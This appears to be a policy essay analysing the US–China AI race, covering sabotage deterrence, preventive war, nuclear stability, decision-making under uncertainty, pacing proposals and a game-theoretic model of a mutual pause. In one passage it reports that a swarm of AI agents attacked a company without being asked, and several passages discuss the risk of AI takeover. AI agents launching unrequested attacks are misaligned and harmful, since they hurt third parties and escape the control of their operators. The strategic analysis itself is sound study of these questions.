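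The blackout example is weaker than it looks. Everybody notices a national blackout, even if nobody has said in advance how large it must be, whereas AI takes over research one task at a time. Delaney points out that the United States could use "salami-slicing tactics", increasing its computing power and training runs so gradually that China never had a clear occasion to act. But Delaney also thinks gradual escalation could show where the line is, because a state that suffers a small cyberattack learns that its rival has become alarmed.

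### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may prefer to go ahead and risk sabotage. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage would succeed 80% of the time, the state would still gain 10 on average by going ahead. The threat deters it only if sabotage would succeed more than 90% of the time, or would also damage other things the state values. If successful sabotage did a further 20 of damage, still with an 80% chance of success, the state would lose 6 on average. But more destructive sabotage is also more likely to start a war.

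Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a very determined state might go ahead anyway. They think the threat would still be useful because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose less alarming methods. If it fortified everything and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

The two camps also disagree about what sabotage can achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja describe AI projects as easy targets because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, many laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. These claims are compatible, since corrupting one training run may be easy even though stopping a whole country's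 AI development for years would be extremely difficult. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably block the attack, which gives states a reason to hurry.

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. He notes that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. The figures are his own judgements, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

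### A follower that expects to be left behind

The first of Delaney's steps depends on whether the follower expects to catch up. If China expects to match each American advance within months, it has little reason to risk a war to prevent one. Delaney lists this among the reasons to think that China will not attack, especially if it can keep stealing models. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney had already questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage with a lead of only months. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that autonomous research might turn such a lead into an overwhelming one. If Chinese leaders came to believe that, they would see a lag that seems tolerable today as an emergency.

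A follower in that position is the declining power in Fearon's theory. The longer it expects to stay behind, the more it gains by acting at once. In the earlier example with the roles reversed, suppose the follower would win with probability 0.3 if it acted now and would have no chance later. Fighting is then worth 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 per period. In peace, the leader could give the follower the whole first prize but would have no reason to share later ones, so peace is worth at most 1. The follower therefore keeps the peace over two periods, when fighting is worth 0.5, but fights over ten, when it is worth 2.5.

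Claiming permanent superiority can provoke the attack that superiority was supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and saying that the United States will continue to lead. Such statements may be meant for American voters, but a Chinese planner who took them literally would conclude that coming second is permanent. Anthropic's hope that tighter controls could "lock in" a lead of one to two years carries a milder version of the same message. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that a side that believes it is losing may react in extreme ways, whether or not it is right.

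The countries furthest behind in AI may have the strongest motive for preventive war. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, singles out Russia, which can't compete in AI as China can. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. American plans that consider only China's response omit this risk.

The leader could try to reassure its rivals, but it would face the commitment problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war most plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AI to dominate others. As a partial remedy, Delaney suggests that the United States could add a rule that its models must not help to overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a model without this rule. The United States might not want to restrict itself in this way, and other countries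 would have to trust that the rule worked.

There are good reasons to doubt that China would go to war over AI. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another to stop research that appears harmless. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

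Rendall and colleagues still think a state might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a place the United States and China could fight over. China's calm about the American lead seems to depend partly on its belief that it can keep up or that superintelligence is far away, and either belief could change.

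### Living with parity

Someone who expects parity and rejects preventive action still has many policies to pursue. Mazarr bases his alternative to MAIM on a different view of progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to change factories, laboratories and armies. No single moment would then give one country control over the rest, so neither side would need to attack to prevent one.

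On this view, the United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI industries. The United States would watch foreign AI closely and keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, so that society could keep working through cyberattacks, engineered diseases and accidents, and AI infrastructure could survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Its goal is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

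Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides constantly prepare to strike first. Mazarr therefore wants to disperse, conceal and fortify data centres, while a supporter of MAIM wants them to remain vulnerable. Delaney notes that this could even mean not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. Every measure that protects American models from theft or sabotage also makes it harder for China to stop an American bid for dominance.

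Which advice is better depends mainly on whether a sudden leap is possible. If it is, a fortified project could frighten a rival into attacking before the fortifications are finished. If progress is gradual, leaving data centres vulnerable only makes attacks more likely. Many kinds of resilience avoid this dilemma. Securing power grids, hospitals and banks, for example, protects people from AI-enabled attacks without protecting anyone's AI project. A planner who can't tell whether a sudden leap is possible could start with such measures.

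Parity also makes adoption more important, since a country can't rely on having better models. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that American security officials are training for a sprint when the real contest is a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to put AI to use. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's view that wide use matters more than invention. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that a country's benefit from AI is what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If one country gains 100 from AI and loses 40, while a more careful country gains 80 and loses 10, the more careful country comes out ahead, 70 to 60.

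Short leads weaken the case for giving up safety rules to go faster. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues that it makes no sense to sacrifice permanent safety for an advantage that disappears in months. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Such percentages are a poor measure, but a lag of four to eight months supports his point almost as well. His argument is weaker if a few months could be decisive, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, or if dropping the rules is necessary to avoid falling behind. He disputes the second possibility, saying that well-designed rules often help innovation.

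### Keeping nuclear forces safe

Deterrence between the United States and China depends less on the two having equally good AI than on whether each could retaliate after an attack. A country with somewhat worse models can still deter an attack as long as enough of its warheads would get through. But deterrence could fail suddenly if AI helped one side find the other's hidden submarines, disable its communications or build a missile defence that works.

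Experts disagree about how likely that is. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*) thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Delaney points out that states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack would probably leave dozens of warheads usable.

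Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, are less confident. They work at or with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their main concern is timing. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI speeds up the discovery of weaknesses, a rival might find them faster than the United States could fix them.

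They also think AI makes the search for weaknesses much cheaper. By their estimate, a team of human experts might spend a million dollars on one unlikely idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. A state could therefore afford to fail an enormous number of times to find one method that works. They want the national laboratories to run such searches on a large scale to learn what a rival might discover.

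Their other proposal is to prepare many different ways of striking back, including designs the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single breakthrough could disable all of them. They admit this could start a destabilising arms race. China would see new American weapons and might not believe they were only insurance.

A state's fear for its nuclear forces can cause harm even if those forces are safe. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state which doubts its ability to retaliate may be quicker to fire in a crisis, or may hand part of the launch decision to a machine. The Soviet Union did the latter with its "dead hand" system, and such automation might appeal most to states that are falling behind. The leading state therefore has some interest in its rival, too, being confident that it can retaliate. American AI that could track China's mobile missile launchers, for example,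 would be valuable in a war, but developing it in peacetime would give China a reason to act before the system was ready.

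## Choosing a policy when the rival's speed is unknown

Whether to defend a lead or prepare for parity depends on whether the lead can last. The evidence doesn't settle that, so a planner has to choose without knowing how fast the rival will move. Jake Sullivan, who called for "as large of a lead as possible" in 2022, has since proposed a method for making that choice. He and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, describe it in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026).

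### Eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman think that confident arguments about AI policy depend on hidden assumptions. To bring these into the open, they ask three questions:

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", levelling off for a long time and staying uneven across skills?
- Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later?

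The three questions have two possible answers each, which gives eight worlds. Each row of the table pairs two worlds that differ only in how hard it is to catch up, and lists the main American policies that Sullivan and Feldman consider for them.

| The other two answers | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, China racing | Consider a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, enforce export controls as strictly as possible, guard models against theft | Keep racing, mainly for defence, and prepare networks, health systems and infrastructure for attacks |
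| Superintelligence, China not racing | Pace development and share AI selectively with allies | Hold back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Bounded progress, China racing | Fund research and industry for the long term, keep export controls | Compete to spread American systems abroad, publish or widely license safe models |
| Bounded progress, China not racing | Concentrate on safety and on benefits at home | Make American systems the default abroad before China offers a cheap alternative |

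If copying is easy, secrecy and export controls lose much of their value, and so does a single national project, because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. Publishing models becomes more attractive, since rivals would get the technology anyway. But Sullivan and Feldman expect chips, electricity, basic research, skilled people and allies to matter, to varying degrees, in most of the eight worlds.

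A planner also has to know why catching up is easy. Sullivan and Feldman point out that chip controls become nearly useless if China develops good chips of its own, but they can still gain time if China catches up through distillation or theft.

It is also hard to tell whether China is racing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. If they aren't racing to the frontier because they lack chips, selling them chips could start that race.

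Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to take the most likely world as a base case, test each proposal against it, and then guard against the most dangerous worlds even if they are less likely. They favour policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse. But they don't say which world is most likely, and officials can't follow this advice without at least a rough probability for each.

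A simpler rule is to expect the worst. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine all upset American presidents' plans. These shocks are a good reason to prepare for surprises, but they don't help planners choose between the two assumptions about catching up, because each assumption has its own worst case.

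### The cost of being wrong

If a government plans for a lasting lead and its rival catches up, its banks and power companies may still be running unpatched software, its army may have counted on having better models than the enemy, and the government may have spent years antagonising the rival. If it plans for parity when it could have kept its lead, it may have sold chips it should have withheld or made concessions it didn't need to make.

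Suppose that wrongly planning for a lead costs 6 and wrongly planning for parity costs 4, while a correct guess costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the rival catches up, planning for a lead has an expected cost of 6*p*, and planning for parity has an expected cost of 4(1 − *p*). Planning for parity is cheaper when

6*p* > 4(1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above 40%. A planner who puts the chance of catch-up at 45% should therefore plan for it, despite thinking that the lead will probably last.

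The size of the possible losses matters as much as the probability. In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that losing the lead in AI would be far worse than falling behind in the nuclear arms race. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, who says the United States could always have closed a missile gap by building missiles faster, but a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may never catch up. If wrongly planning for parity therefore carries a loss of 54 instead of 4, the threshold rises from 40% to 90%.

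If a country that falls behind can never catch up, as Brose argues, then China can't catch up, because it is behind now. The United States would be in danger only if it slowed down so much that China passed it before self-improvement made the lead permanent.

Planners can also mix the two plans. Suppose a mixed plan costs 2 if the rival catches up and 1 if the lead lasts.

| Plan | Cost if the rival catches up | Cost if the lead lasts | Expected cost at *p* = 40% |
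|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting lead | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Parity | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Mixed | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |

With these numbers, the mixed plan is best if the probability of catch-up is between 20% and 60%. Two advisers who put it at 25% and 55% should therefore recommend the same policy, even though they disagree a great deal about China.

### What belongs in a mixed plan

Some policies are useful whether or not the rival catches up. Fixing security flaws in software protects a country from criminals today and from an equally capable rival later. Using AI in more factories and offices raises productivity even if the country lacks the best models. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack deter a rival however advanced its AI is.

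Protecting laboratories against theft helps to defend a lead, and it remains useful under parity because laboratories would still have to keep dangerous models from terrorists and smaller states. But anyone who relies on the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for dominance wants AI projects to stay vulnerable.

Some policies that otherwise look similar differ in how easily they can be reversed. The US government can refuse a chip licence this year and grant it next year, but it can't take back chips that it has let Nvidia sell. A developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Refusing chip licences isn't fully reversible either, because a Chinese chip industry that develops under the controls will not disappear when they end.

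The AI Frontiers proposal to let the limit on chip sales rise with China's own production is a good example of a mixed policy. Officials would have to measure that production but not predict it.

### The argument over pacing

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed in the summer of 2026. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. In the debate over the following months, people disagreed about safety and about how much the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

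In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, which made progress much faster, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing could provide this time without the United States losing its lead.

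That is a strong assumption, because a year or two is longer than the four to eight months by which Chinese models trail. It could still be true, since a leader that slows down still makes progress, and its follower has less to copy.

The invented leader is 30 points and six months ahead. Suppose AI becomes dangerous 60 points above the leader's present level. At five points a month, the leader gets there in a year. Slowing to 2.5 points a month would give it an extra year, and slowing to about 1.7 would give it two. The table shows the result for a follower that copies four of its five monthly points and for a follower that copies only one.

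| Time gained | Follower that copies four points | Follower that copies one point |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Leader finishes 12 points ahead | Follower overtakes after 15 months |
| Two years | Leader finishes 5 points ahead | Follower overtakes after 11 months |

Amodei's assumption holds in this example if Chinese developers depend mainly on copying, but is badly wrong if they don't. The example leaves out AI's effect on the speed of research, which could help either side.

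By November, Amodei was calling for legislation. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Instead, he proposed mandatory risk assessments and testing, outside evaluators working at the companies, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

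The AI Futures Project answered the next day with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, in which Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is far shorter than that, he thinks the United States needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that Washington is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but as slowly as the United States could without losing, and also try to slow China down.

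Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree less about the size of the lead than about how long the safety work will take. A well-managed lead might be enough if the work takes one year, but ten years is longer than anyone's estimate of the lead.

The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much time various measures would gain. The last estimate in the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

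| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one major training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research, which Anthropic is trying | 2–4 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days | 2–5 months |
| Limiting research on better models to 15% of a company's compute | About a year |

Only the 15% limit would gain more time than the present lag. Larsen and Dean think even the year it would gain would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

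Gan also finds that some ways of slowing down can backfire if the rival keeps racing. In his scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader has to use older models for its research, a rule much like Amodei's waiting period, its own risk falls but the combined risk rises to 87%. The rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower draws close. If the leader instead puts 5% of its compute into better models and 25% into safety from the start, the combined risk falls to 41%. These results come from a scenario, but they give some support to the AI Futures Project's preference for limits on research compute.

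Parrack, writing for Forethought, is more optimistic because he thinks the United States' lead in compute, which would take China years to close, matters much more than its few months' lead in research. With about nine times as much compute as China, the United States could match China's research speed using a fraction of its chips. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as China does, let its lead grow, and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

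Parrack adds that racing is not always faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a steadier developer might lose little time. But his advice depends on the compute lead lasting and on the laboratories becoming secure enough to prevent theft. He discusses what would happen if export controls failed, if China pooled its chips and the United States could not, or if the United States lost its lead by accident.

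Thiessen objects that slowing down would give China the lead. That could happen if Chinese developers do most of their own research and the United States slows down a lot for a long time. It is much less likely with a 14-day waiting period. Lifland and colleagues reply that pacing would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The essay *America First* asks whether the United States could pace alone, since the case for coordinating with China assumes that China might otherwise overtake it.

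Thiessen also leaves out much of the risk of racing. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer matter. In October, Sullivan, who wants to keep the lead, put it at about six months and warned against sacrificing safety to preserve it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

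### How long a mutual pause could hold

An agreement with China would let both countries pause without either falling behind. In Gan's scenario, a one-year mutual pause cuts the risk of catastrophe to 27%, hardly better than the 29% from a one-year pause by the leader alone. But the leader can't pause alone for longer than a year without losing its lead. A two-year mutual pause cuts the risk to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme, but the risk is 79% if it can't.

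The difficulty with a pause is that either country might cheat. Gan assumes that both stop improving their models but continue their safety research, so the capability gap stays the same. But their compute still doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips and needs less time to catch the stopped leader.

Gan treats the choice as a game with four possible payoffs:

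- 2.5 for each country if both pause
- 3.2 for a country that cheats without the other responding in time
- 1.0 for each if both race
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whether or not the other pauses, so both race and get 1.0. With monitoring, inspectors may find the cheating in time for the other country to restart, which also leaves both with 1.0. If they have a 32% chance of doing so, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as pausing. Inspectors therefore need at least a 32% chance of finding the cheating before the follower catches up.

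As the catch-up time shrinks, monitoring has to work faster to have the same chance of success, and this costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time of a cheating follower | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
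| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

After 18.9 months of the pause, the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months and the cost reaches 1.5. From then on, the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement, even though the gap between their models hasn't changed.

The date depends on many assumptions. The follower's six-month lag and initial twelve-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan assumed the growth in compute, the cost of monitoring and the leader's twelve-month window to cheat. He says the values he gives to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. He also counts being overtaken during the pause as a loss in itself, although in his scenario the leader would still reach the final milestone first.

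Changing the assumptions moves the date a great deal:

| Change | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 months |
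| The follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace instead of 13% | 2.5 months |

The last row matters most for the pacing debate. Parrack's compute comparison implies that a Chinese laboratory's own research runs at about 53% of the American pace. A follower that strong would leave even less time. An agreement with a rival that does its own research would need much cheaper monitoring from the start.

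The finding that catch-up time shrinks during a pause is much more reliable than any of these dates, because it assumes only that the follower's compute is growing. If a treaty's inspectors need ten months to find cheating, they would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. Negotiators could require faster detection each year, or also limit the growth of compute. Even then, the 32% standard only makes cheating unattractive on average. A country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, and many governments would want that chance to be lower.

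### Policies that change the rival's speed

All these calculations assume the rival's speed is fixed but unknown, when each policy also changes it. Export controls reduce the rival's compute, though they may push it to build its own chip industry sooner. Keeping the best models private limits what the rival can distil, and better security limits what it can steal. A leader that races also gives its rival better models to copy than one that paces.

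The follower may also change its goals. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence first and China had not been racing, it would start almost at once.

A planner therefore needs a separate probability of catch-up for each plan. In the earlier example, wrongly planning for a lead causes a loss of 6, and wrongly planning for parity causes a loss of 4. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of catching up if the government plans for parity. The expected loss from that plan is 4 × 0.5, or 2. If the chance were also 50% under a plan for a lead, parity would be the better choice, because 50% is above the 40% threshold. But if planning for a lead brings strict controls and better security that cut the chance to 30%, its expected loss is 6 × 0.3, or 1.8, slightly less than for parity. If it instead alarms the rival into a crash programme and raises the chance to 60%,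 its expected loss is 3.6.

Anthropic's claim that tighter controls and less distillation could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months is a conditional forecast. Evidence that China is close behind today can't refute it, because the US government has not yet done what Anthropic recommends. tilmanr and Schaeffer list several things China gets from the United States, including distillation, training environments bought from other companies, and researchers who return to China. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively fixable.

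### What to watch

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track how fast the frontier is advancing, how quickly rivals reproduce new abilities, and shifts in Chinese investment. The table lists more specific indicators for each. The thresholds are rough judgements, and a planner with a different purpose should set different ones.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Reading that favours planning for catch-up | Reading that favours planning for a lasting lead |
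|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag on broad or private tests | 4–8 months | Under 3 months on several tests | Over 12 months for two major Chinese releases in a row |
| Time to match American models that the public can't use | 4–5 months, in one case | About the same as for public models | At least twice as long |
| Lag of Chinese models trained under the new distillation defences | Unknown until about spring 2027 | Unchanged | Several months longer |
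| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | About 4% | Above 15% and rising | Still falling after the foreign memory runs out |
| American advantage in total compute | 7 or 9 to 1 | Below 4 to 1 | Above 12 to 1 |
| China's largest AI project | No known national pooling of chips | Beijing pools chips in one project | Chips stay divided among companies |
| Security of American laboratories | Probably too weak to stop a determined state | A rival steals a frontier model | Outside tests show that a state would probably fail |

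Even the latest estimates differ between observers. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months and the advantage in compute at about seven to one. A few weeks earlier, Parrack put the compute advantage at nine to one. Because these figures come from different people, the difference is little evidence that the advantage shrank. Similarly, Ahmed's projected nine months should not count as a longer lag until tests confirm it.

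National compute totals can also mislead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough compute in one laboratory to match American abilities. It judged that China had enough chips to match an American training cluster of about 100,000 chips and might keep pace with clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. But it expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continued. If a Chinese national project kept up with the largest American clusters, that would be a reason to plan for catch-up, even if the United States still had more compute overall.

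Planners should set their thresholds for changing policy before they see new evidence of the rival's progress. In 1947 the CIA's analysts explained away good evidence that the Soviet Union had more uranium than they believed. It is harder to explain away a surprising number after writing down in advance what it would mean.

They should also decide how far each reading ought to move them. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that China depends mainly on American technology, in which case the lead can last, and that it depends mainly on its own research, in which case it will catch up. The planner expects the new restrictions to lengthen the lag beyond nine months with a probability of 60% if China depends on American technology, and 10% if it doesn't. If the lag does grow that much, the chance of catch-up falls from 50% to

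(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

If it doesn't, the chance rises to about 69%. In the earlier example, the mixed plan was best between 20% and 60%, so either result would justify abandoning it.

Real evidence will be harder to interpret. The new distillation defences began in October 2026, and the limits on renting chips abroad take full effect in February 2027. If Chinese models fall further behind later in 2027, a planner will have good evidence that the United States can defend its lead, but won't know which measure widened the gap.
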